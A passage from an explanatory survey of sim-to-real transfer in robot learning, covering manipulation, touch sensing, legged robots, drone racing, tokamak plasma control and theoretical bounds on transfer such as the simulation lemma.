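| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% |

This is the same pattern as in CoinRun, but with far fewer scenes, presumably because the policy was pretrained. All the policies were trained with the same amount of compute, so those with more scenes had less practice in each. That may be why the benefit leveled off after about 25 scenes.

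On a real arm with one webcam, the VLA's success rate rose from 21.7% before simulated practice to 75% after it, with 120 attempts each across 12 scenes. Many of these scenes had objects or colors that were missing from the simulated practice. This is good evidence that simulated practice can improve a policy that began with real data. But of the policies trained in simulation, the team tested only the one trained on all 100 scenes on the real arm, so the evidence that having many scenes helps comes from simulated tests. Every task was to put one object on top of another, so the results show that this skill worked with new objects and backgrounds, but not that the robot could learn new skills.

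The researchers found that they hardly needed system identification, as long as the real and simulated arms both reached their commanded positions. This makes sense for picking things up, where the arm spends most of its time moving through air, but assembly allows less error.

### Tight fits and soft grippers

To push a peg into a hole, a robot has to keep the parts in contact while it searches for the right alignment, and simulators are worst at modeling contact. A stiff arm that is slightly off will jam the peg or push hard against the rim. One remedy is compliance, which means letting the robot give way when something pushes back.

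In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Dynamic Compliance Tuning for Industrial Insertion* (2023), a learned model adjusted the controller to change how stiffly the arm responded to contact. With no further training on the real arm, it inserted round pegs in 100% of attempts and rectangular pegs in 90% when the clearance was 0.05 millimeters, less than the width of a typical human hair. With a clearance of 0.02 millimeters, the rates were 90% and 70%. Two other methods failed most of their attempts.

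The gripper can also be soft. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*, describes an experiment at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The policy was trained in a simulator with a rigid gripper, using domain randomization, and the compliant gripper was used only on the real robot. With the table raised by 6 millimeters, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts with the rigid gripper and 63.3% with the compliant one. The rate of safety stops fell from 53.3% to 16.7%.

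The percentages are consistent with 30 attempts per gripper. If so, the drop in safety stops is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the increase in lifts is less certain. An error smaller than the width of a pencil still caused the soft gripper to fail in more than a third of attempts.

The real robot did better with the compliant gripper, even though the gripper made it less like its simulator. A team that only tried to make its simulator more accurate would have missed this solution.

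Policies for two-armed assembly have also transferred to real arms, but with looser parts. In *Learning to Centralize Dual-Arm Assembly*, one arm held a peg and the other a block with a hole, and the policies transferred without domain randomization. The clearance was 2 millimeters, 40 times the clearance in the easier of the industrial tests. The researchers had matched the simulator closely to the real setup and expected each arm to compensate for some of the remaining error.

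### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks led a robotics group at MIT for many years, and his current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well from the data companies are collecting. He mainly criticizes Figure and Tesla, which said they would train their robots on videos of people doing manual work.

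Brooks starts with speech recognition, image labeling and language models, three successes of machine learning. In each case, he says, engineers first converted the raw signal into a form that kept the important information. For speech and images, they could build on decades of work on recording and transmitting sound and pictures for people. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and play back touch.

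He then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A video of her hands would not record what she felt, so Brooks concludes that a robot trained on such videos lacks the information it needs.

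He also doubts that a policy is the right thing to learn, because it maps current sensor readings to an immediate action. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

Brooks acknowledges that some researchers collect touch data. He praises a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that has a robot hand attached about ten centimeters from the wearer's own. The wearer moves the robot hand and feels some of the forces on its joints, while sensors on its fingers and palm record touch. In his May 2025 essay *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, he mentioned that gloves used to collect data for humanoids sometimes record forces. *DexMani* (2026) used human demonstrations to pretrain a network that combines vision and touch for tasks such as unscrewing bottle caps and turning faucets.

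His argument is strong against learning from video alone but weaker against practice in a simulator, which doesn't need recordings of human touch. A simulator can compute the force on each fingertip, and a policy can learn through RL which forces lead to success. But the computed forces have to resemble real sensor readings. OpenAI didn't use its robot hand's touch sensors because their readings would have been hard to simulate. Each fingertip sensor measured the pressure of a fluid in a small balloon, and the reading also changed with temperature, air pressure and the shape of the contact.

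OpenAI's hand turned blocks and Rubik's cubes without a sense of touch, so touch is not necessary for every task that requires nimble fingers. The match demonstration fits this, since the woman eventually lit the match, although she still had feeling in the rest of her hand. OpenAI's hand also had help that a household robot would lack, because it worked in a cage where a motion-capture system tracked its fingertips and three cameras tracked the object.

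*Vision-force-fused curriculum learning for robotic contact-rich assembly tasks* compares a policy trained with a camera to one trained with a camera and force readings, after moving both to a real robot. The holes were 0.37 to 1 millimeter wider than the pegs. The policy with only a camera worked, but the success rate with force readings was 20% higher. This supports Brooks's view that touch matters, at least for tasks where the camera can't see the point of contact well.

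Le Fil Robotique's *InsertAnything* (2026) describes a newer way to include touch. The system learned precise insertion in simulation, without human demonstrations or further training on the real robot. It reduces touch to the three-dimensional force on the gripper's fingertips and smooths the signal. The policy uses this signal to search for the hole even when its estimate of the hole's position is wrong. These three force values are a tiny fraction of what a human hand senses, but a simulator can compute them reasonably well. They are also a simple example of the engineered signal that Brooks says learning needs, and they didn't require large recordings of human touch.

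Brooks's objection to policies is partly out of date. OpenAI's policies had memory, so their actions depended on earlier events as well as current sensor readings. The Rubik's cube system also worked roughly as Brooks recommends, with a plan of separate moves and a policy that used sensors to carry out each one. But a conventional program, Kociemba's solver, supplied the plan, and no comparable program exists for tasks such as tidying a kitchen.

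### Tasks that remain unreliable

OpenAI's hand handled rolling objects poorly. After further training with an eight-sided prism instead of a block, the policy reached a median of only five targets in a row, and with a ball no more than a few. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected that the ball was harder because they had not randomized how objects roll, or because it was more sensitive to details the simulator left out, such as screw holes in the hand. The hand also broke often, and repairs could change how it behaved.

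Even simple placing is unreliable with some objects. The VLA that Choi and colleagues trained put an eraser on a notebook in all ten attempts, but succeeded with a screwdriver in only five of ten. It picked up the right teacup every time, but failed half the time to stack it on another. Across all the scenes, 18.3% of attempts involved bad grasps or dropped objects, and 6.7% involved misunderstandings such as choosing the wrong object. Before the simulated practice, grasping and dropping errors had affected 66.7% of attempts, so practice helped most with handling, though handling is still the larger problem.

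Brooks wants humanoids to do much harder things. He cites his colleague Benjie Holson's list of tasks that an eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. None of the robots in these experiments had to pick up cloth or deal with anything sticky, and a simulator that treats every object as rigid can't give them practice at either.

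## Transfer experiments with legged robots, drones and fusion plasma

Four-legged robots trained only in simulation have walked through mud, snow and tall grass, which simulators model as poorly as cloth or peanut butter. Researchers have also transferred simulator-trained policies to racing drones and a fusion experiment. Much of this progress came from measuring the parts of a machine that simulators get wrong, and from training policies to infer the rest from the machine's recent motion.

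### A learned model of a leg motor

ANYmal is a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. Each of its 12 joints has a motor that drives the leg through a spring. The spring helps the robot survive impacts but makes it hard to predict how much torque (turning force) a command will produce. An earlier mathematical model of these motors had nearly a hundred parameters.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, replaced the equations with a small neural network:

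1. They made the real robot move its feet in wave patterns of many sizes and speeds, while someone pushed it around. With 12 identical motors recording at once, they had over a million measurements in less than four minutes.
2. They trained the network to predict a joint's torque from its speed and its position error (the difference between the commanded and actual angles), both now and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. The short history lets the network account for delays and for internal states that no sensor measures.
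3. They put the network into the simulator. The policy chooses a target angle for each joint, the network converts it into a torque, and ordinary physics equations compute how the body moves.
4. They trained policies with RL on 30 versions of the simulated robot, with slightly different masses and dimensions.

The network's predictions were off by an average of 0.97 newton-meters on recordings of the finished policies, compared with 5.74 for an ideal motor model, which assumes that the motor delivers any torque instantly. The simulator still ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and no training session took more than 11 hours on a desktop computer.

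The researchers also trained policies with the ideal model and with a conventional one that they had tuned for over a week. Under both policies, the real robot fell before completing a step, its legs shaking violently. With the policy trained on the learned model, it walked for five minutes without a failure. Given the same commands as the best existing controller, this policy missed the commanded speed by an average of 0.14 meters per second, compared with 0.23 for the controller, and used 20% less power. A second policy ran at 1.5 meters per second, 25% faster than ANYmal's previous record and close to the 1.58 it reached in simulation. A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions tested, including one almost upside down.

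Because the training was otherwise identical, this is strong evidence that the motor model caused the difference in results. The policies also kept working for more than three months, even after the team installed a drive with a spring three times as stiff. But all of these tests took place on flat ground in a laboratory.

### Teacher and student

On rough ground, the robot also has to handle terrain it knows little about. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues wanted ANYmal to walk outdoors using only its joint sensors and an inertial sensor, which measures how the body tilts and accelerates. Training with RL on these inputs alone did not succeed within a reasonable time, so the researchers split the training into two stages.

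They first used RL to train a "teacher" policy with privileged information, including the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, and the forces on the feet. They then trained a "student" that received only a history of sensor readings. The student learned to reproduce two of the teacher's outputs, its action ā and its internal summary of the terrain l̄, by minimizing

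L = (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

where a and l are the student's own versions. The second term can shrink only if the student works out what the ground is like from how its legs have been moving.

In the second stage, the student controlled the simulated robot while the teacher supplied the correct action for every state the student reached. This gives the student examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, which ordinary behavioral cloning does not. A human could hardly label millions of such states. The training program also favored terrain that the current policy crossed 50% to 90% of the time, much as XLand's filter selected tasks of medium difficulty.

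All the training terrain was rigid, with shapes such as hills and steps. In a real forest, the student never failed, while the previous controller often fell in mud, thick vegetation and loose branches. On moss, the student walked more than twice as fast as the previous controller. It could also climb steps of up to 13.4 centimeters with a 10-kilogram load, which it had never carried in training. In an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, it drove two robots through four one-hour missions without a failure. If that amounts to four hours of walking, the true failure rate could still be as high as one every 80 minutes, at the 95% confidence level.

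Lee and colleagues conclude that simulating the full variety of the physical world may not be necessary. One reason may be that different obstacles call for similar responses. When a front foot caught on a step, the robot lifted it up to 22.5 centimeters on the next try, instead of about 13. Nobody had programmed this reflex, and it probably also helps when a foot is stuck in mud or brambles.

A robot that senses the ground only through its legs has to walk cautiously, and it will walk off a cliff if commanded to because it can't detect the drop in advance. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues therefore added a height map of the terrain from laser scanners or depth cameras. Such maps are often wrong outdoors. Tall grass looks solid, snow can leave the map empty, and a shiny metal floor can look like a trench. The team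 trained the student on maps with noise, offsets and gaps, so that it learned to use the map when it was reliable and otherwise to rely on what it sensed through its legs.

In ten attempts at each height, the controller without a map began to fail often at steps of 20 centimeters. The new controller, which used a map, reliably climbed 30.5-centimeter steps and doubled the top speed on flat ground to 1.2 meters per second. ANYmal also completed a 2.2-kilometer mountain hike in 78 minutes, two minutes longer than a hiking planner's estimate for people. It did not fall, and stopped only for a loose shoe and a battery change. The step trials are better evidence of what the map contributed, because the hike was a single run and the older controller was not tested on it.

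### Adapting within half a second

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed another way to use privileged information, called rapid motor adaptation. They worked with the A1, a relatively cheap 12-kilogram robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. In the simulator, 17 numbers describe the robot's circumstances, including its load, friction, the strength of each motor and the height of the ground. A network compresses them into eight numbers, z, and the policy chooses its action from the current state x, its previous action and z:

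a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z_t)

On the real robot z is unknown, so a second network, φ, estimates it from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

ẑ_t = φ(x_{t−50:t−1}, a_{t−50:t−1})

If a leg moves less than the robot commanded, the load may be heavy or a motor weak. The policy runs 100 times a second and the estimator 10 times. Both learn entirely in simulation, and training them took about 27 hours on a desktop computer with one GPU.

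Estimating z is easier than estimating the 17 original quantities. As with the heavy, slippery cup and the light, grippy one, different combinations can produce the same motion. The policy doesn't need to tell them apart if they call for the same action. A comparison in simulation supports this reasoning. The test conditions went somewhat beyond the training range and changed during each run:

| Policy | Success rate in simulation |
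| --- | --- |
| Receives the true z | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Plain domain randomization | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 quantities directly | 56.5% |
| Rapid motor adaptation with the estimator switched off | 52.1% |

The physical A1 crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It succeeded in 90% of attempts on an oily plastic sheet, 80% on piles of cement or pebbles, and 70% going down steps on a hiking trail, although its training had not included stairs. It could usually carry 12 kilograms, which equals its own weight. With the estimator switched off, it rarely fell when carrying more than 8 kilograms, but it didn't move forward.

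The indoor tests had only five attempts each. Even a robot with a true success rate of 55% would succeed in all five about one time in 20. The researchers did not test plain domain randomization on hardware, to avoid damaging the robot, so the method's disadvantage is established only in simulation.

In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a robot arm trained to push a box to a target position. Policies that estimated the physics from recent motion did better on the real arm than policies trained with plain domain randomization. The best way to train the estimator differed between this task and a simulated control problem.

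### Swift: a racing drone

Professional drone racers wear headsets that show the view from their drone's camera, and fly the drones at more than 100 kilometers an hour. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous racer that uses only its onboard camera, inertial sensor and computer. One part of the system estimates the drone's position and finds the next gate. A small policy network then sets the thrust and rotation. The policy learned in a simulator in 50 minutes, with rewards mainly for approaching the next gate and keeping it in view.

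At racing speed, motion blur causes large errors in the position estimate, and air resistance is hard to model. The team therefore recorded three real flights, about 50 seconds in all, while a motion-capture system measured the drone's true position. From these data they built residual models, which predict only the difference between the simulator and reality. For the drone's acceleration,

a = a_sim(s, c) + a_res(s, c)

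where s is the drone's state and c the commanded thrust. The correction a_res comes from the five most similar moments in the recorded flights.

The errors in the position estimate were less predictable. For these, the team used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate many plausible series of errors. Each series drifts gradually, as real errors do. The researchers then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator. A second round of flights and training hardly changed it.

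Swift did not use domain randomization for the drone's physics. In simulated tests with realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics, Swift finished in every case, while a policy trained with domain randomization and a conventional controller following a precomputed fastest path both failed to complete even one lap. At first only Swift had used real flight data, so the comparison was unequal. When the other two had the same model of sensor errors, they improved but still did not complete the track reliably.

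Three human champions then had a week to practice on a 75-meter track with seven gates before racing Swift over three laps:

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, by half a second. But if Swift and its opponents were evenly matched, it would still have about a one in five chance of winning at least 15 of 25 races. The races therefore show that it flew at the champions' level, but not that it was better. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, although the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many frames a second.

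Swift lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate, and only two because it was slower. It had no information about the other drone, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind, while human pilots can slow down when they have a safe lead. Human pilots can also often fly on after a crash, which Swift had not been trained to do. They cope with changes in lighting, whereas Swift's perception can fail if the track looks different from its training images. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest collecting data under more varied conditions. The correction models were also fitted to data from the race track itself, so the races did not test whether they would work elsewhere.

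### Controlling plasma with magnets

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, away from its walls. Some plasma shapes hold heat better than others, but a tall, narrow plasma tends to drift up or down and needs constant correction. Engineers usually combine separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and must redo much of the design work for each new shape.

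Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced this system with a single network on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The researchers, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, gave the network about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements, and it set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. Each calculation had to finish within 50 microseconds, which limited the size of the network. A second network, which estimated future rewards, ran only during training, so it could be larger and have a memory. The simulator was slow, and training usually took one to three days even with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

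The team modeled the delays and noise of the real sensors and power supplies, and varied properties such as the plasma's pressure within ranges taken from earlier experiments. If the policy entered conditions in which the team knew the simulator was inaccurate, it received a penalty or the episode ended. This stops a policy from exploiting a simulator's flaws, as the navigation agents in Habitat had done by sliding along walls, but only if the engineers already know about the flaws.

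The policy then ran on TCV with no further training. A conventional controller created each plasma and handed control to the policy after less than a tenth of a second. In the main test, the plasma's current was off by 0.62 kiloamperes on average, and its outline by 0.75 centimeters. The researchers had considered errors of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimeters acceptable. In other runs, policies produced a shape planned for the international ITER reactor and held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. These figures measure accuracy within individual runs and don't give a failure rate over many repetitions.

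DeepMind's follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), reports up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation and at least three times faster training on new tasks, with supporting experiments on TCV. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a related method that shaped plasmas precisely on TCV. In simulation, one of its networks could control many shapes. The paper lists routine operation as future work.

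### Humanoids: walking and soccer

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a peer-reviewed DeepMind study, a miniature humanoid robot learned through RL to play simplified one-on-one soccer. It learned to walk, turn, kick, block shots, get up quickly after falls and anticipate where the ball would go. The same methods may be riskier on an adult-sized robot, which would fall farther.

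Companies have since shown larger humanoids, but mainly in demonstrations. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a walking controller for the Figure 02 robot. Thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties practiced in parallel, collecting years of experience in a few hours. The reward encouraged the policy to imitate recorded human walking, follow speed commands, save power and withstand shoves. On the real robot, a feedback loop corrects each motor's torque about a thousand times a second to compensate for inaccuracies in the motor simulation. A video shows ten robots walking with the same network and no individual adjustments. This suggests that the policy tolerates differences between machines, but Figure does not report the number of falls or hours walked.

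Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (September 2026) reports a similar transfer for a more complex task. The company's pretrained robot model, S1, played soccer in simulation against recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only objective. After 140 simulated years, it had learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle. The company then ran the policy on a real humanoid.

The training involved more human guidance than this description suggests. Before S1 played against itself, it practiced dribbling and kicking in drills that each had their own reward and a human example, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). Skild AI had also pretrained it partly on videos of people. SIMA 2 was trained in a similar sequence of pretraining, imitation and practice. Humanoids Daily also reports that Skild AI has yet to publish the details of the transfer. The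 company's announcement includes no match results or count of falls, so it shows that the robot can play but not how well or reliably.

### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

These policies correct their errors quickly. Kumar and colleagues' robot chose a new action every hundredth of a second, and the plasma controller chose one every ten-thousandth. If a leg is slightly misplaced, the next few commands can correct it. A robot hand can also react quickly, but it usually can't recover a cup that has already slipped out of its fingers.

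Contacts are also shorter. In the basic rhythm of Lee and colleagues' trot, each foot stays on the ground for about 0.4 seconds, so an error in the simulated contact has little time to build up before the next step starts a new one. A drone in flight touches nothing, and magnets keep the plasma off the walls. By contrast, a hand turning a block has to manage several contacts continuously, so small errors can add up until the block falls.

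Another advantage is that the simulator mainly has to model the machine itself. ANYmal's rigid parts and good bearings behave much as the equations predict, and engineers can measure the motors once and reuse the measurements for every later task. A kitchen robot repeatedly handles new objects whose weight and friction are unknown. The ground outdoors is unknown too, but a walking robot only has to push against it, while a hand often has to move an object to an exact position without damaging it.

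Finally, the goals are easy to express as numbers that the simulator already computes, such as forward speed, distance to the next gate or the error in a plasma's outline. It is harder to write a reward for hanging up a shirt neatly. Even for walking, the reward needs some care. Kumar and colleagues' reward had ten terms, including penalties for wasted energy and jerky movement. With the penalties at full strength from the start, the simulated robot learned to stand still. The team solved this by increasing the penalties gradually. Hwangbo and colleagues needed about two days to design the reward for walking, and a week to design the one for getting up safely after a fall.

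These explanations fit the results, but the experiments did not vary the four factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### One task per policy

Each policy is narrow, even when it works in many places:

| System | What one policy did | What it could not do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ANYmal, 2019 | Followed speed commands on flat ground | Get up after a fall, which needed a separate network |
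| ANYmal, 2020 | Trotted over rough ground in a given direction | Use another gait or notice a cliff |
| Swift | Raced on one track | Recover from a crash or take account of its opponent |
| TCV controller, 2022 | Produced one planned series of plasma shapes | Carry out the other demonstrations, each of which needed its own policy |

Lee and colleagues' robot crossed real mud and snow after practicing only on hard ground in simulation. This is some of the best evidence that a skill learned in simulation can cope with physical conditions the simulator never included. The walking policies handled large changes in the transition rule T, but the reward R stayed the same because the task was always to walk where the robot was told.

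These experiments did not test OpenAI's claim that varied experience helps an agent learn new tasks. Engineers could reuse their simulators and training methods, but usually had to train a new policy for each task. To control two plasmas at once, for example, Degrave and colleagues changed the reward and the starting conditions, switched to an earlier model of the plasma current, and trained a new policy from scratch. Reusing the simulator and training method saved a lot of design work, but people still had to define the new task.

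Skild AI's approach is closer to what OpenAI had in mind, because soccer practice starts with a model that already has other skills. The company says it is extending self-play to everyday tasks. A useful test would be whether soccer practice helps the model learn one of those tasks in fewer attempts.

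## What has been proved about transfer from simulation

The transfer experiments cover only the machines and conditions tested, whereas proofs can be more general. Most of these proofs put an upper bound on how much return a policy can lose on the real system when the simulator is slightly wrong, or when nobody knows which of many simulators is right.

### The simulation lemma

Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, call the simulation lemma perhaps the first theoretical result on transfer in RL. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. The simplest form of the lemma assumes that the simulator and the real system give the same rewards, between 0 and R per step, but differ slightly in the probabilities of what happens next. The difference, e, is the total variation distance between these probabilities,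 the share of probability that would have to move to make them match. If a grip holds 90% of the time in the simulator and 89% in reality, e is 0.01.

The value of a policy in a state is its expected return from there on. It can't exceed R + γR + γ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − γ). Let Δ be the largest difference, over all states, between the policy's value in the simulator and its value in reality. The proof has four steps:

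1. A state's value is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. The rewards are the same, so any difference comes from the next state.
2. Where both systems reach the same next state, its value differs by at most Δ.
3. The simulator also sends up to a share e of the probability to the wrong states. That changes the average by at most e × R/(1 − γ).
4. Together, Δ ≤ γΔ + γeR/(1 − γ). Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives

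Δ ≤ γeR / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, e = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. The largest possible value is 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing when the error is one percent per step.

The bound is too pessimistic by about a factor of two here. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the simulator misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, which eventually comes to more than all of it. In fact, at least 99% of the remaining overlap survives each step, so after 100 steps the two systems still agree on at least 37% of the probability. Their corrected bound is

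Δ ≤ R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − e))

which comes to 49.7 in the example. Nobody can improve on this without further assumptions, because one simple case reaches it exactly. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step while standing. It never falls in the simulator, but in reality it falls with a probability of 1% per step and can't get up. Its value is 100 in the simulator and 50.3 in reality.

These figures compare one policy in two systems. A designer also wants to know how much worse the simulator's best policy would do in the real system than the best policy there. The simulator may underestimate the value of the best real policy by as much as 49.7 and overestimate the value of its own best policy by the same amount, so the gap is only guaranteed to be at most twice as large, or 99.5. Keeping even one policy's value within 5 points of the prediction would require an error per step of no more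 than about 0.05%.

### Why practice usually does better

The worst case depends on mistakes the robot can't undo. If the fallen robot has a 10% chance of getting up at each step, its real value rises from 50.3 to 91.7, even though the simulator's error about falling is unchanged. This fits the success of walking robots and drones, which correct small errors many times a second.

The lemma also uses the largest error in any state, including states the robot never visits. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version that replaces this with the average error over recorded data and adds a term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data.

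Total variation is a crude measure for physical motion, too. If a simulator without randomness puts a cup at 10.0 centimeters and the real cup stops at 10.1, the two distributions don't overlap and e is 1. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance that accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. Its bound then depends on how quickly the expected cost changes with position, since a millimeter matters little in the middle of a table but a lot at the edge.

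For linear-quadratic control, there is a proof that feedback limits the harm from small model errors. In these problems, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the controller should minimize a loss that adds up squares of states and actions. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied a controller designed as if the estimated model were exact. Once the model error is small enough, the extra loss compared with the best controller grows only with the square of the error, because the loss is almost flat near the best controller. Halving the error therefore cuts the extra loss to a quarter.

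The proof shows how fast the loss shrinks as the model's error shrinks, but it is a poor guide to the size of the loss on a given machine. One version of the bound contains the fifteenth power of a number that describes the system, and if that number is 2, this factor alone is 32,768. The bound also holds only when the error is small enough. A more cautious controller, designed for a range of possible models, tolerates larger errors, but the bound on its loss shrinks only in proportion to the error.

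In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off. Domain randomization with a well-chosen range of models improves at the best possible rate as data accumulate, but robust control, the cautious approach, does better when data are scarce.

### A family of simulators that includes the real one

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* covers a much wider class of systems, but assumes that one of the simulators matches the real system exactly. Training draws one of M simulators at random, with equal odds, for each episode of H steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The paper also assumes that training finds the policy with the highest average return across the simulators, among all policies, including those with memory. The theorem bounds this policy's loss, which is the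 best possible return on the real system minus the policy's return there.

Memory matters when a robot doesn't know what kind of floor it is on. Suppose a rough floor and a slippery floor look the same. A step earns 1 point if the robot takes a long stride on the rough floor or a short stride on the slippery one, and nothing otherwise, so the best possible score in a 1,000-step episode is 1,000. A policy without memory that always takes long strides scores 0 on the slippery floor. One that picks a stride at random at each step falls about 500 points short of the best score on either floor.

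A policy with memory can use its first steps to find out which floor it is on. Suppose a test step earns no points, and the foot slips 80% of the time on the slippery floor and 20% on the rough one. If the robot takes 15 test steps and goes by the majority, it is wrong about 0.4% of the time. It loses about 19 points on average, 15 from the tests and 4 from wrong choices. In an episode ten times as long, taking 25 tests keeps the average loss to about 29 points. Kumar and colleagues' walking robot similarly estimates its circumstances from the last half second of motion.

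The theorem gives the same slow growth whenever any two simulators differ clearly in at least one situation that the robot can test. Other cases are harder:

| Collection of simulators | How the loss can grow with the number of steps H |
| --- | --- |
| Finite, with a clear difference between every two | At most like log³ H |
| Finite, possibly with very similar members | At most like √H, apart from logarithms |
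| Continuous range, with similar results near the real system | At most like √H, apart from logarithms, divided by the chance of drawing a simulator close to the real system |
| Finite, but some states can't be reached again | Like H in the worst case |

A loss that grows like √H becomes negligible per step in a long episode. The paper also proves that for some collections no policy can avoid a loss of this order. The last row shows the same problem as the robot that can't get up. If the first slip breaks the robot, it can't use what it has learned. The other results therefore require that the robot, if it chooses its actions well, can get from any state to any other within an average of D steps.

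The proof doesn't need to know what the trained policy does:

1. Construct a simple policy that tests first and then acts, and show that it loses at most C points in every simulator.
2. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most C.
3. Its losses in all M simulators therefore add up to at most M × C.
4. No loss can be negative, so the loss in any single simulator, including the real one, is at most M × C.

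For the two floors, this gives a limit of about 38 points. With 100 simulators and the same C, the limit is 1,900, more than the 1,000 points available. In the full bound for similar simulators, the loss is of the order D√(M³H log(MH)). Even with M = 10 and D = 10, and ignoring an unknown constant, this drops below H only after about 1.7 million steps, or 4.6 hours at the walking robot's 100 actions a second. So the theorem explains why randomization with memory can work, but it doesn't predict how well it will work on a particular robot.

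The bound gets worse when parameters vary over continuous ranges. If a tenth of one parameter's range is close enough to the real value, a random draw has a 1 in 10 chance of being close. With ten such independent parameters, the chance that all are close is 1 in 10 billion, and the bound is useless. OpenAI's robot hand worked with many randomized parameters, so the bound must be far too pessimistic there.

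*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) improved the log³ H in the table to log H. The researchers also criticize the growth with M³, which they attribute partly to ignoring data from the real system. They studied a method that first fits the distribution of simulators to such data, and proved that the distribution concentrates around the true parameters given enough data. As in ordinary system identification, the data must be informative enough to tell the possible parameters apart.

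### When one past observation is enough

A September 2026 result shows the value of memory in an example small enough to check by hand. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, consider a system with one number as its state:

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1

The controller must choose u to bring x to zero when a is unknown. If it does nothing, the magnitude of x grows by 10% a step. If it always applies a fixed multiple of the current state, u_t = k·x_t, each step multiplies x by a + k, which must lie between −1 and 1. No single k works for both values of a, because k has to be between −2.1 and −0.1 when a = 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 when a = −1.1.

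The rule u_t = −0.21·x_{t−1}, which uses the previous state instead, works for both systems. Starting from x = 1, with 0 as the state before that, the system with a = 1.1 goes through 1.1, 1, 0.87, 0.75 and 0.64. The other system goes through −1.1, 1, −0.87, 0.75 and −0.64. The previous state has the same sign as the current one in the first system and the opposite sign in the second, so the rule pushes both toward zero.

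The researchers also trained controllers to balance ten simulated pendulums upright, with random masses and lengths between 0.5 and 5. Whenever training stalled, they increased the number of observations the controller used. The cost began to fall substantially once the controller used five observations, which cover 0.04 seconds.

No linear rule, however long its memory, can stabilize both versions of the system x_{t+1} = x_t + b·u_t, where b is either 1.1 or −1.1. The same push moves the state in opposite directions in the two versions, and the controller isn't given the sign of b. A nonlinear rule could push once, measure which way the state moves, and set the direction of later pushes accordingly.

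For three or more systems, no general procedure can determine how much memory a linear rule needs. Fujinami and colleagues prove that their training method finds the best linear rule of a given memory length, but only for very similar systems. The difference the proof allows between systems shrinks as the memory gets longer, even though a longer memory is most useful when the systems differ a lot.

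### A real system outside the family

If every simulator leaves out the same thing, such as a flexible joint, the real robot is not in the family at all. As and colleagues construct a case in which every simulator is close to reality and the trained policy is still unsafe. An agent chooses between two actions, and each may lead to a state that brings both reward and danger. In one version of the example, the safety limit allows a 60% chance of reaching that state:

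| Action | Chance in every simulator | Chance in reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 60% | 70% |
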